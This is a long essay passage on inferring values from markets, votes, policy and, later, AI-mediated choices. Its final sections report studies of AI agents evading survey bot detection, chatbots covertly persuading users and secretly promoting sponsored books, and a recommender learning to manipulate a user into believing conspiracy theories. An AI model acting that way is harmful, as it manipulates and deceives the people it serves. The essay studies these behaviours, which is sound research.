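Thirty years later, Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, let random traders set the prices. They used a continuous double auction, in which buyers can make bids and sellers can make offers at any time, and a trade happens whenever a bid and an offer meet. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the design. Each market had 12 traders, with a private value for every unit for each buyer and a private cost for each seller. Graduate business students traded in some markets and computer programs in others, under five patterns of supply and demand.

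The simplest programs picked prices at random from 1 to 200. A second set also picked prices at random but could never make a loss, so buyers bid below their value and sellers asked above their cost. The experiment measured efficiency, the total gains from trade as a share of the largest gains possible. The students and the programs that could not make a loss both achieved about 99 per cent, while the unrestricted programs managed about 90 per cent or less. Sunder recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023) that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug.

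A single trade helps explain the result. When a buyer who values something at $100 gets it from a seller whose cost is $60, the gain is $40. The price only determines how they divide the gain, so a random price between $60 and $100 leaves the total unchanged. Efficiency falls if they never agree, or if somebody who values the item less gets it instead. Repeated bidding makes a failure to agree unlikely, and the ban on trading at a loss keeps out many of the buyers with lower values. Sunder reports that efficiency still averages at least about 80 per cent in a simplified version with one ideal pair of traders and an unlimited number of others who ought not to trade.

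Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses a budget constraint and credited the result to the rules of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that the ban is not a budget constraint. A budget stops people from spending money they don't have, but it lets someone with $500 pay $150 for a thing worth $100 to them. No auctioneer could forbid such a purchase without knowing what everyone privately valued. Traders who never accept a loss are already acting on their values, if only in a minimal way. This objection seems right, and it distinguishes Gode and Sunder's model from Becker's. Gode and Sunder's traders had values that limited every bid, whereas Becker's shoppers had no values to find.

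Gjerstad and Shachat also show that the random traders' prices never settled. In a typical trading period, their prices had a standard deviation of 8.53, compared with 1.70 for human traders. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, add that even the average price can be far from the equilibrium if supply and demand are not symmetrical. A market can therefore get goods to the people who value them most while its prices are a poor guide to what the marginal buyer would pay.

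### When consistent people make an inconsistent market

The combined purchases of many people who shop at random can look like the choices of one rational person. Combined purchases can also look irrational when each shopper is rational. Suppose Dana and Eli each have $40 to spend on bread and beans, and we observe what they buy at two sets of prices.

| | Bread $2, beans $1 | Bread $1, beans $2 |
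|---|---|---|
| Dana | 20 bread, 0 beans | 14 bread, 13 beans |
| Eli | 13 bread, 14 beans | 0 bread, 20 beans |
| Together | 33 bread, 14 beans | 14 bread, 33 beans |

Dana and Eli each choose consistently. Dana could not have afforded her second basket at the first prices, when it would have cost $41, and she chose it as soon as she could. Eli gave up his first basket only when he could no longer afford it. But suppose an observer sees only the totals and attributes them to one shopper with $80. At the first prices, this shopper buys 33 bread and 14 beans, although the basket bought later would have cost only $61. At the second prices, the shopper switches to that later basket, although the original would have cost only $61. No single ranking of the baskets explains both purchases.

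The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, proved in the 1970s, shows that even if everyone in an economy is perfectly rational, the market's excess demand (what people want to buy minus what they have to sell) can respond to prices in almost any way. The only restrictions are that it must change without sudden jumps, depend only on relative prices, and balance overall in value, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.

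Economists have often avoided the problem by modelling everyone as one "representative" consumer. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, says this is unjustified and usually leads to misleading conclusions. The model is safe if an extra dollar would be spent on the same things whoever received it, but this is clearly untrue of the ten people who wanted medicine. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that a representative can share the structure of people's preferences only under very strong restrictions on what those people are like. A reward function fitted to market totals may therefore not describe any person's values, even if it fits the totals perfectly.

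### Could a market be an agent of another kind?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has suggested that markets resemble agents without a single utility function. An outsider usually can't drain a market's resources by offering it a cycle of trades, because some participant would lose by one of the trades and refuse it. In this respect a market is as coherent as a careful person, but its choices also depend on who owns what within it.

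Suppose a market contains 100 kilos of rice and 100 of tea, and two traders. Priya's welfare is 2 ln(rice) + ln(tea), and Tom's is ln(rice) + 2 ln(tea). If Priya owns nearly everything, a kilo of tea trades for about half a kilo of rice. If Tom owns nearly everything, it trades for about two kilos. The market holds the same goods in both cases, but an outsider who offers a kilo of rice for a kilo of tea will find a taker only in the first.

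A market can pass up a guaranteed gain even if its preferences are about who has what rather than about totals, which would explain why its choices look inconsistent when we add up the goods. Suppose an outsider offers two deals. In the first, Priya loses one kilo of rice and Tom gains two kilos of tea. In the second, Priya gains three kilos of rice and Tom loses two kilos of tea. Priya refuses the first deal and Tom refuses the second, though together they would have left Priya two kilos of rice better off and Tom where he started.

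Critics of Wentworth's view answer that sensible traders would avoid this by accepting both deals and having Priya give Tom a kilo of rice, so that both came out ahead. If people can make side payments and agree on what is fair, a group of them might act as one agent after all. This is a good argument about how very capable traders would act, but it describes few existing markets, because people who trade in the same market mostly never meet. It also needs a standard of fairness that prices don't contain. An observer can't learn from the price of rice whether Priya and Tom would think it right for the gain to go to her, to him or to both.

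Wentworth suspects that individual people are also better described as markets of this sort than as agents with one utility function. On that view, Ana's choices of chocolate at her desk and fruit in the shop might be a compromise between parts of her with different preferences, and it would be a mistake to look for one reward function behind both. The idea is attractive as a description of Ana, but it makes the observer's task harder, because someone still has to decide how much each part should count.

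### Why use prices at all?

The main argument for prices is that they combine knowledge that no one person has. Friedrich Hayek asked in 1945 how a market could coordinate buyers and sellers when each knows only their own circumstances. Experiments with people are fairly encouraging. In one of Sunder's classes, six buyers and six sellers traded without knowing each other's values or costs, and prices quickly settled in the low $80s. Someone who knew all twelve traders' values and costs would have predicted a price between $82 and $86. The students didn't need a survey or an understanding of the whole market to reach these prices.

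A price reflects scarcity as well as what people want. If the price of a medicine doubles, more people may be ill, or a factory may have burned down. Buyers can respond sensibly without knowing which, and those with a good substitute will leave the doses to others. An observer trying to learn what people value does need to know, because only the first explanation involves a change in what people want. Sales figures would help. If the price and the quantity sold both rise, demand has probably increased, whereas a higher price with fewer sales suggests a shortage.

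Influencing a price also costs money. Anyone can tell an interviewer that a dose is worth $100 to them, but someone who wants to raise the clinic's price from about $55 to about $75 has to buy two of the five doses, for around $150. They are then left with medicine they don't need, and reselling it would bring the price back down. This makes a price harder to fake than an opinion, except for people who can easily afford to spend $150.

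## What do votes, laws and public spending reveal about values?

When the clinic's medicine was sold, a rich buyer with a headache could outbid a poor one who was seriously ill. An election gives each of them one ballot, so votes may be a fairer record of what a population wants than purchases. But a ballot doesn't show how much the voter cares, and their choice depends on the voting rule, the candidates and what they expect other people to do.

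### What a ballot can show

Mara, an invented voter, is choosing between three candidates, and whoever gets the most votes will win. A Green victory is worth 10 to her, a Centre victory 6 and a Right victory 0. The Green candidate is far behind in the polls. Mara puts the chance that her ballot will decide between Centre and Right at 1 in 10,000, and between Green and Right at 1 in a million. A vote for Centre is therefore worth about 0.0006 to her, and a vote for Green about 0.00001. If she wants her ballot to affect the result, she votes for Centre. Strategic voters choose this way, by considering the cases where their ballot would decide the result. If the Right candidate withdrew, Mara would vote Green, even though her values hadn't changed.

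Strategic voters often still vote for their favourite candidate, because that candidate is already a front runner. In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) used data from Japanese general elections to separate voters who think strategically from voters who abandon their favourite. They estimated that 63.4 to 84.9 per cent of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of these strategic voters chose someone other than their favourite. The estimates are ranges because the same preferences can lead to several results, depending on what voters expect of one another. In a draft, Kawai and Watanabe (2010) had put the share of strategic voters between 75.3 and 80.3 per cent, so the exact figure probably depends on details of the model, but in both versions the estimated share of voters who deserted their favourite was small.

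An observer who allows for strategic voting can infer less from each ballot. An earlier draft, Watanabe and Kawai (2009), assumed that nobody votes for the candidate they like least. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways. If Mara always votes for her favourite, her vote for Centre leaves two possible rankings. If she may be voting strategically, it leaves four, because it rules out only the two that put Centre last.

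To narrow these down, the observer would need to know what Mara had heard about the other voters. *On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (Myatt, 2007) models voters who must unite behind one of two challengers to defeat a status quo they dislike, when each voter has only a private impression of which challenger is more popular. Strategic voting stays limited in this model because each voter has less reason to vote strategically when more of the others do.

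What a vote reveals also depends on the voting rule. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) simulated elections under eight rules. The Hare rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers their votes, was the least vulnerable to strategic voting overall. Range voting, in which people score every candidate, could show how strongly they feel, which a simple cross cannot, but it was among the most vulnerable. Ordinary plurality voting, the rule in Mara's election, gave losing candidates the strongest incentive to leave the race, so even a sincere vote may show only a person's favourite among those who stayed.

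All this assumes that people vote to affect the result. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that people often vote to express support, much as fans cheer for a team without expecting to change the score. If a tax would cost someone $100 and their ballot has a one in a million chance of deciding the result, the expected cost of voting for the tax is a hundredth of a cent. Ana's vote for a sugar tax may therefore reveal which side she likes to be on, but little about whether she would pay to have the tax.

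The Boltzmann formula gives some support to this view. Suppose a designer grounds a ballot in its effect on the result, β is 1, and a voter has 10 units of reward at stake and a one in a million chance of being decisive. The formula predicts that she will vote for the better candidate with probability 0.5000025. Real voters are much more consistent. To match their behaviour, the designer could raise β enormously, treat each ballot as if it decided the election alone, or give the voter a reward for expressing herself, which would make a vote more like a remark to a doctor than a purchase.

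### Verdicts that belong to nobody

Even if every ballot were sincere, the result might not match anyone's views. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a client damages. By law, he owes them if there was a valid contract (p) and he broke it (q).

| | Valid contract (p) | He broke it (q) | He owes damages (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
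| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts p, a majority accepts q, and a majority rejects "p and q". If the court votes on the verdict, the builder pays nothing. He has to pay if it votes on the two questions and applies the law to the answers, even though two of the three judges think he shouldn't. The same opinions can produce either ruling, so an observer who doesn't know the procedure can't infer from the ruling what most of the judges believe.

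In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that this problem is general. No procedure can accept every consistent combination of opinions, count all members equally, treat every proposition the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements. In *Group Agency* (2011), they conclude that to stay consistent, a group must sometimes adopt a judgement that most of its members reject. They argue that a group organised to do this can be an agent in its own right, with attitudes that depend on its members' attitudes but don't match them one by one. As with market totals, a reward function fitted to a court's rulings might predict them well without describing any of the judges. A good fit would still leave open whether anyone ought to satisfy the court's preferences as well as those of its members.

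Kenneth Arrow had proved a similar result about rankings in 1951. It concerns rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. If such a rule puts x above y whenever everyone does, and its ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two, then it must follow one particular person's preferences, whatever everyone else wants.

### Motorways

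Economists have nonetheless often treated a government as a single chooser and tried to infer what it wants. One such attempt helped bring the Boltzmann formula into economics. According to Econlib, a graduate student at Berkeley asked Daniel McFadden in 1965 for help with data on where California's highway department had chosen to put freeways. Existing methods worked better for choices of quantity, such as how much sugar to buy, than for choices between distinct options.

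In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, McFadden (1975) set out a method for inferring an organisation's decision rule from the results of its decisions. In a companion paper with the same title, McFadden (1976) applied the method to the California Division of Highways. He tested what form the division's cost-benefit calculation took, how the division implicitly valued indirect benefits and costs, and whether political factors influenced the routes.

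The method gives each route a score and uses the Boltzmann formula to relate the scores to the department's choices. For example, suppose each extra $1 million in construction costs lowers a route's score by 0.2, and each home in its path lowers it by 0.01. Avoiding one home then matters as much as saving $50,000. McFadden claimed only that the department behaves as if it followed such a rule. Perhaps no engineer ever put a price on a home, and the $50,000 reflects how often residents blocked a route.

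### Taxes

The inverse-optimum method uses a tax schedule to infer how much weight a government gives to people at each level of income. It assumes that the government has already chosen the schedule it thinks best, so no small change would improve matters. Suppose a slightly higher top rate would take €1 from top earners if they carried on as before, but they would respond by earning less, which would cost the treasury 40 cents. The government would gain 60 cents to spend on others. If it is content to leave the rate alone, it must regard €1 in the hands of top earners as worth 60 cents of public money, so their weight is 0.6. In a simple version of the model,

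weight on top earners = 1 − e × a × t/(1 − t)

Here t is the top tax rate, and e is the percentage by which people's earnings rise when the share they keep of each extra euro rises by 1 per cent. The number a is the average income of top earners divided by the gap between that average and the threshold for the top rate. If e is 0.25 and a is 2, a top rate of 50 per cent implies a weight of 0.5, and a rate of 60 per cent implies 0.25. The weight is negative at rates above about 67 per cent, as though the government would give up revenue to make the rich poorer. Economists can extend the calculation to lower incomes, because a higher marginal rate at €30,000 takes money from everybody who earns more than that.

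The method needs a good estimate of how people respond to tax. If e is really 0.125, the 60 per cent rate implies a weight of 0.625, two and a half times as high.

*Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) reduces this problem in an unusual way. Before each Dutch national election since 1986, the major parties have submitted detailed plans to CPB, an economic policy bureau, which publishes an analysis of their effects. The plans are serious proposals, since 92 per cent of the measures in the coalition agreement for 2012 to 2017 had already appeared in election programmes. Jacobs and colleagues studied the tax and benefit plans of four parties in the 2002 election, ranging from the Socialist Party to the conservative-liberal VVD. They used CPB's estimates of how people respond to taxes, so they worked from the same information as the parties.

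All four plans implied more weight for the poor than for the rich, and the gap was larger in the left-wing plans. But the highest weights went to people in the middle. In the existing tax system, the weights rose from the working poor to about the 25th percentile of earners, then stayed roughly level until about the 50th. At the top they were slightly below zero. The negative weights disappeared when the researchers assumed that people respond half as much to taxes, but the higher weight on the middle remained.

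The parties also differed from one another much less than their speeches suggested. Jacobs and colleagues measured how far the weights in each party's plan departed from those of the existing system, relative to the variation already in that system. The departure was 2 to 3 per cent for the Labour Party and the VVD, 5 per cent for the Christian Democrats and 14 per cent for the Socialists.

Some of the inferred weights are hard to believe. The Socialists planned to withdraw a child subsidy once a family's income reached €90,000. This implies that they cared much more about families just below that income than about those just above it, but it is more likely that someone picked a round number. Jacobs and colleagues call their results political weights rather than social ones, because a party may choose a tax plan to win votes or to find coalition partners.

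When researchers ask people directly, the answers can be quite different. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) reports a British survey in which the median weight on an improvement for people at level 2 of the survey's scale was twice the weight on one for people at level 8. Respondents from households with £60,000 or more expressed somewhat greater aversion to inequality than those with under £20,000. The survey differs from the Dutch study in country, date and method, so this comparison can't show that Dutch parties ignored their voters' views about fairness.

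### Who gets a cash transfer

A programme that gives priority to one group may value that group more, or the group may simply gain more from the help. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, try to separate the two, using PROGRESA, a Mexican programme of cash transfers to poor families that began in 1997. They assume that officials ranked households roughly by

gain = w × (b₁Δv₁ + b₂Δv₂ + b₃Δv₃ + a)

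The weight w depends on the kind of household. Each Δv is the transfer's estimated effect on consumption, children's sick days or missed school, and each b is the importance of that effect. The constant a is the value of giving the household money regardless of these effects. If two households have equal priority but the first would gain 3 and the second 2, the second must have 1.5 times the weight. To fit the whole ranking, the method applies the Boltzmann formula repeatedly, first to choosing the top household from all of them, then to choosing the next from those left.

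PROGRESA offered good data on its effects because officials randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000. On average, the transfers raised consumption by about 16 per cent and reduced sickness by 0.165 days per child, but had little effect on school attendance. Consumption rose more in Indigenous households than in others. The researchers then fitted the weights to the programme's ranking of 7,767 households with children, and in 2023 asked 429 Mexican residents how they would set priorities. The figures below are on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no favouritism.

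| Household characteristic | Priority in the programme | Implied weight | Residents' stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.065 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.071 |
| Each additional member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.015 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.065 |

Indigenous households had much higher priority because they stood to gain so much, but the ranking implied a weight for them about 16 per cent lower than for other households. After the researchers allowed for differences in benefit, the ranking still favoured households that were poorer, larger or less educated. It also implied a higher value on consumption than the households' own choices did. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) suggests that the programme's designers may have worried that parents weren't spending enough on their children.

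The result for indigenous households depends on how the researchers measured benefit. They used the logarithm of consumption, which treats a 10 per cent rise as equally good for everyone and so already counts each peso as worth more to the poor. When they used pesos instead, the weight on indigenous households became positive, but it was still much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. The residents' answers are also less certain than the table suggests. An earlier version of the paper, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), reports a 2021 survey of 315 people in which the stated weight on indigenous households was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

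Separating weights from benefits also requires characteristics that affect how much a household gains but that officials didn't care about in themselves. Björkegren and colleagues use details such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. It is plausible that officials didn't care about these details, but this is another assumption about values that can't be inferred from the ranking. If officials did favour households because of them, the method would wrongly count that favour as an interest in consumption or health.

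More fundamentally, it is unclear whether anybody made the trade-off that the method infers. Officials first used income per person to classify households as poor or not. They then built a statistical score that approximated this classification from characteristics such as housing, occupation and indigenous language. They were predicting who was poor, not who would benefit, so an indigenous language may have raised a household's score only because it helped to predict a low income. Björkegren and colleagues call their weights only "consistent with" the policy, and they note that officials may have had different beliefs about its effects.

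### One price for a year of life?

If public policy reflected a single set of values, we would expect spending on different kinds of safety measures to stop at about the same cost per year of life saved. Otherwise, officials could save more years for the same money by moving it from expensive measures to cheap ones. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 measures in the United States and adjusted the figures to make them comparable. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. At these medians, the money needed to save one year of life by controlling toxins would save about 147 years through medicine.

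These figures alone can't show whether officials were consistent. Economists analyse proposals as well as measures in force, and if officials rejected the one that cost $10 billion, they were behaving consistently. Medians also don't show the highest cost officials would accept. A better test would compare the most expensive measure they adopted in each field with the cheapest one they turned down. Controlling toxins may also prevent illness and protect wildlife, which a cost per year of life leaves out. But if a year of life is worth $19,000, those benefits would have to be worth 99 per cent of the median toxin measure's cost to justify it. It seems more likely that several agencies, with different laws and budgets, never compared what they spent per year of life. Official values of a statistical life are partly an attempt to make them do so.

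### Voters, officials, bargains and accidents

The choices of politicians and officials can be compared within one policy, Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. Eliasson and Lundberg (2010), in *Do cost-benefit analyses influence transport investment decisions?*, examined 479 proposed road and rail investments with completed cost-benefit analyses. The average net benefit was 0.41 kronor per krona invested. The 90 investments that the government picked at the outset averaged 0.45, barely better than a random selection. The transport authorities and regions then chose another 152, which averaged 0.91. The projects that nobody chose averaged 0.01.

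The planners' choices implied that they valued benefits to freight more, and road safety less, than the official guidelines recommended. A single set of weights fitted to the whole plan would not describe the values of either the planners or the politicians. Even the government's choices are doubtful evidence of what ministers wanted in 2008, because most of the 90 projects it chose were left over from the previous plan, and construction had already started on some of them.

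A later study of Sweden and Norway, *Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2015), again found that Swedish civil servants responded strongly to the ratio of benefits to costs, while politicians responded weakly and only on small projects. In Norway, neither benefits nor costs seemed to affect which roads the authorities selected. Governments in both countries tended to favour regions where they had strong electoral support.

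Voters' wishes can therefore influence policy without counting equally. Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023), in *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, studied California's high-speed railway, which voters approved in a 2008 referendum. Support was higher in areas that stood to gain more from the line. The researchers compared the proposed route with alternatives and inferred that its planners cared strongly about winning votes. Planners who ignored politics would have put the stations closer to the dense metropolitan areas, where votes were harder to sway. A person's weight in such a policy therefore partly reflects how easily a station could change their vote. Competition between parties for the many middle-income voters may similarly explain the high weight on this group in the Dutch tax plans.

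Bargaining can make a group appear to weigh people's interests in a way that none of its members does. Suppose three districts share the cost of public works equally. A bridge in any district costs 9 and is worth 7 to the people there. The representatives of the first two districts agree to build a bridge in each. Each of those districts pays 6 and gains 7, while the third pays 6 and gains nothing. An observer who treats the legislature as one agent will infer that it gives people in the first two districts at least three times the weight of people in the third. But each representative cares only about their own district, and a deal between the second and third would have made the first seem the least valued. Similarly, Jacobs and colleagues suggest that Dutch parties stay close to the existing tax system partly because they will need coalition partners after the election.

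The case for inferring officials' values from policy is strongest for the Swedish planners, who chose among many comparable projects using estimates of their benefits. It is much weaker for a tax schedule that has accumulated over decades or a score designed to predict poverty. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that officials or campaigners could calculate the weights implied by a proposed policy and ask whether people accept them, even if nobody intended those weights. When Mexico revised its poverty score in 2003, the implied weight on indigenous households rose from −0.174 to 0.062. This was close to the weight residents said they wanted when asked twenty years later, though the match may also have been accidental.

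## Whose action is it when an AI helped to produce it?

A law combines the wishes of many people, and an observer has to work out whose wishes it reflects. One person's email, survey answer or grocery order now raises a similar problem, because an AI model may have supplied part of it. The model has its own tendencies, which come from its training rather than from the person using it.

Suppose Ana does half of her weekly shopping herself and leaves the rest to an AI agent, a program that can browse a shop and pay. She buys chocolate over fruit 2 times in 10, as before. The agent, told only to get a snack, buys chocolate 9 times in 10. Chocolate then makes up 55 per cent of the snack choices on her account, and with β at 1 the Boltzmann formula implies that she values it 0.20 more than fruit, whereas her own choices implied that she valued it 1.39 less. If a software update makes the agent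 buy chocolate only 1 time in 10, chocolate falls to 15 per cent of the record and she seems to value it 1.73 less than fruit, though her tastes have stayed the same throughout.

### Answers that nobody gave

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early attempt to measure the problem in text. They paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise abstracts. They used keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text to estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. Summarising suits language models unusually well, so the figure may not apply to other tasks.

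*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that answers whole surveys by itself. It evaded detection 99.8 per cent of the time, on checks that included logic puzzles and questions designed to expose a machine that answered too well.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a survey company's panel, where the company tracks each account over time. They distinguish between people who get help with their wording, people who hand an agent the survey link, and agents that run panel accounts with no human involved. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is still useful for value inference, because someone who gets help with wording may be expressing their own opinion.

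In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did. Only 2.4 per cent of the people failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent at Prolific to 41 per cent at Mechanical Turk. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests passed them, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

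The suspect answers also changed a result. The survey asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed. The Mechanical Turk average was significantly higher than the in-person average until the researchers removed the suspect answers. Anyone who sends an agent to do their surveys presumably finds this acceptable, so the agent may have given roughly the right answer for its owner without the owner considering the question.

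A study funded by Prolific found less contamination. It flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood points out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't examine its detection tool. Still, both studies suggest that the problem depends heavily on where researchers find their participants.

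Neither result rules out a lot of less obvious help from AI. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss people who use a language model to improve their own answers. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 per cent of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, though people also copy text for other reasons. Machine-written answers could make a population look more united than it is. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* finds them more alike and more positive, particularly about social groups, than answers people wrote before ChatGPT. Raters whose judgements train language models could introduce the same distortion if they use AI.

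### Purchases the agent chose

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had AI models shop in a mock online store that displayed eight products. They told the models that the customer had no particular requirements. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one particular fitness watch 45 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25 per cent.

The researchers shuffled the products and fitted the Boltzmann formula to the agents' choices. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top was worth 1.22, enough to offset roughly doubling its price. An observer who attributed the purchases to the customer would conclude that the customer would pay twice as much for a watch because it was higher on the page. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. After an update, Gemini favoured the top row instead of the bottom.

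People also favour products near the top of a page, and the study had no human shoppers for comparison. But the three models differed so much that at most one could have closely matched human habits. Customers usually say something about what they want. Agents prompted to prioritise price became more sensitive to it, though position still affected their choices.

These models were from 2025, and later ones may make fewer mistakes without being more neutral. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty leading models chose between tasks and then had to perform the ones they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences. The choices were about the models' own work, so they don't show that the same models would impose their preferences when choosing for a shopper.

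In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an agent, and then choose from 13 new pairs. An agent that saw a person's earlier choices matched 74 per cent of the new ones, and an agent that saw only the instructions matched 71 per cent. An agent that saw just two earlier choices did as well as the one that saw the instructions. Either agent would therefore have chosen differently from its user more than a quarter of the time, although some of the mismatch probably arose because people choose erratically between lotteries. When asked which agent should act for them, people did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

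When an agent makes the purchase, an observer could treat the instruction as the person's action and the agent as part of what connects that action to its outcome. The spacecraft players' key presses likewise made sense only in light of what they thought the keys did. If Ana believes that "get a snack" will bring her fruit, the chocolate that arrives is poor evidence of what she wanted. The agent may also be mistaken about the options. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models this possibility formally. The observer must then consider two choice sets, the one Ana had in mind and the one the agent perceived.

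Instructions are useful only if somebody keeps them. Gupta (2026), in *The Delegation Blind Spot*, imagines two guests whose agents book the same hotel, one because it is quiet and the other because it is near a meeting. The bookings look identical, so the hotel can't tell from them whether to invest in soundproofing or transport. The hotel could have the same problem if the guests booked for themselves, but when agents book, the reason may already exist in writing. In a simulation with invented customers, Gupta tried to work out which of two improvements the customers would value more. Gupta could settle none of nine such comparisons from the agents' choices alone, but settled seven by reading the preferences supplied to the agents.

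### Choices that follow persuasion

A person can write every word and make every payment themselves and still be acting on a wish that an AI has just given them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for British policy positions in text conversations. On a 100-point scale, the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Its advantage over debaters disappeared when the debaters had received extra coaching and the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Persuasion correlated closely with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not they were accurate.

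In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence. Economists usually trust a choice more when it costs money, as this one did. But the researchers detected no effect of either conversation when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An observer who recorded people's choices straight after such a conversation would mostly be recording a temporary effect.

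Covert persuasion seems much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, support for a specific payment had shifted by 1 percentage point, statistically indistinguishable from zero, though a finer scale of attitudes showed a small effect. Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted support by 21 points.

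Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the argument, because the chatbot rarely had an opening to raise it. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the result, since people whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. The comparison may also overstate the effect of the open conversation, because the researchers measured it immediately, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that such effects fade. Velez and colleagues note that they used a restrained instruction rather than a model trained to persuade, so a determined company might achieve more.

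### Systems that change what they measure

Those chatbots influenced people because someone told them to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how a system could learn to do so without any such instruction. They add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which determines their reward function and which the system's actions can change. A system that learns from people's reactions as they happen, as a recommender trained on clicks does, maximises

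R(s₁, a₁; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂; θ₂) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ; θₙ)

The person's preferences at each step determine the score of that step's action. In the paper's example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. It also makes him a believer, so each later one scores 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him three conspiracy theories scores 100 in total, and the system learns to show them. An observer who then applied IRL to Bob's clicks would correctly conclude that he likes conspiracy theories.

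Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he had started as a believer, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later had doubts. It could also push someone like Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life, into becoming one. A stricter rule lets the system act only when every version of the person would prefer the result to being left alone, which in Bob's case rules out every action. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either encourages unwelcome influence or is too cautious to be much use.

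The same numbers would fit a tutor who gets a reluctant pupil to love mathematics. Carroll and colleagues point out that mathematics alone may not be enough to distinguish legitimate influence from illegitimate influence. Covert persuasion had a weak effect in the chatbot experiment, but this is limited reassurance because the chatbot followed a fixed instruction and had no chance to learn which kinds of influence worked.

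### Tests of ownership

A designer might decide whether a choice belongs to a person by asking whether that person initiated it, could have refused it, or endorses it afterwards. These tests can give different results for the same choice.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed these books near the top, 22.4 per cent of readers chose one. When a chatbot tried to persuade readers to choose them, 61.2 per cent did, and fewer than a quarter noticed any bias. If every book was otherwise equally appealing, the Boltzmann formula implies that readers valued sponsorship at 0.14 in the first case and 1.84 in the second, even though the sponsored books were picked at random.

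Readers could then swap their book for $1, and about a third kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Suppose a reader learned that her book was sponsored, kept it, and endorses that choice. She set out to find a book, but the chatbot prompted her interest in this one. She could have refused it, though she didn't know at the time that the chatbot was promoting it. If we ask about this particular title, her choice fails the first test. It passes the second only if a person can refuse influence they haven't noticed, and it passes the last.

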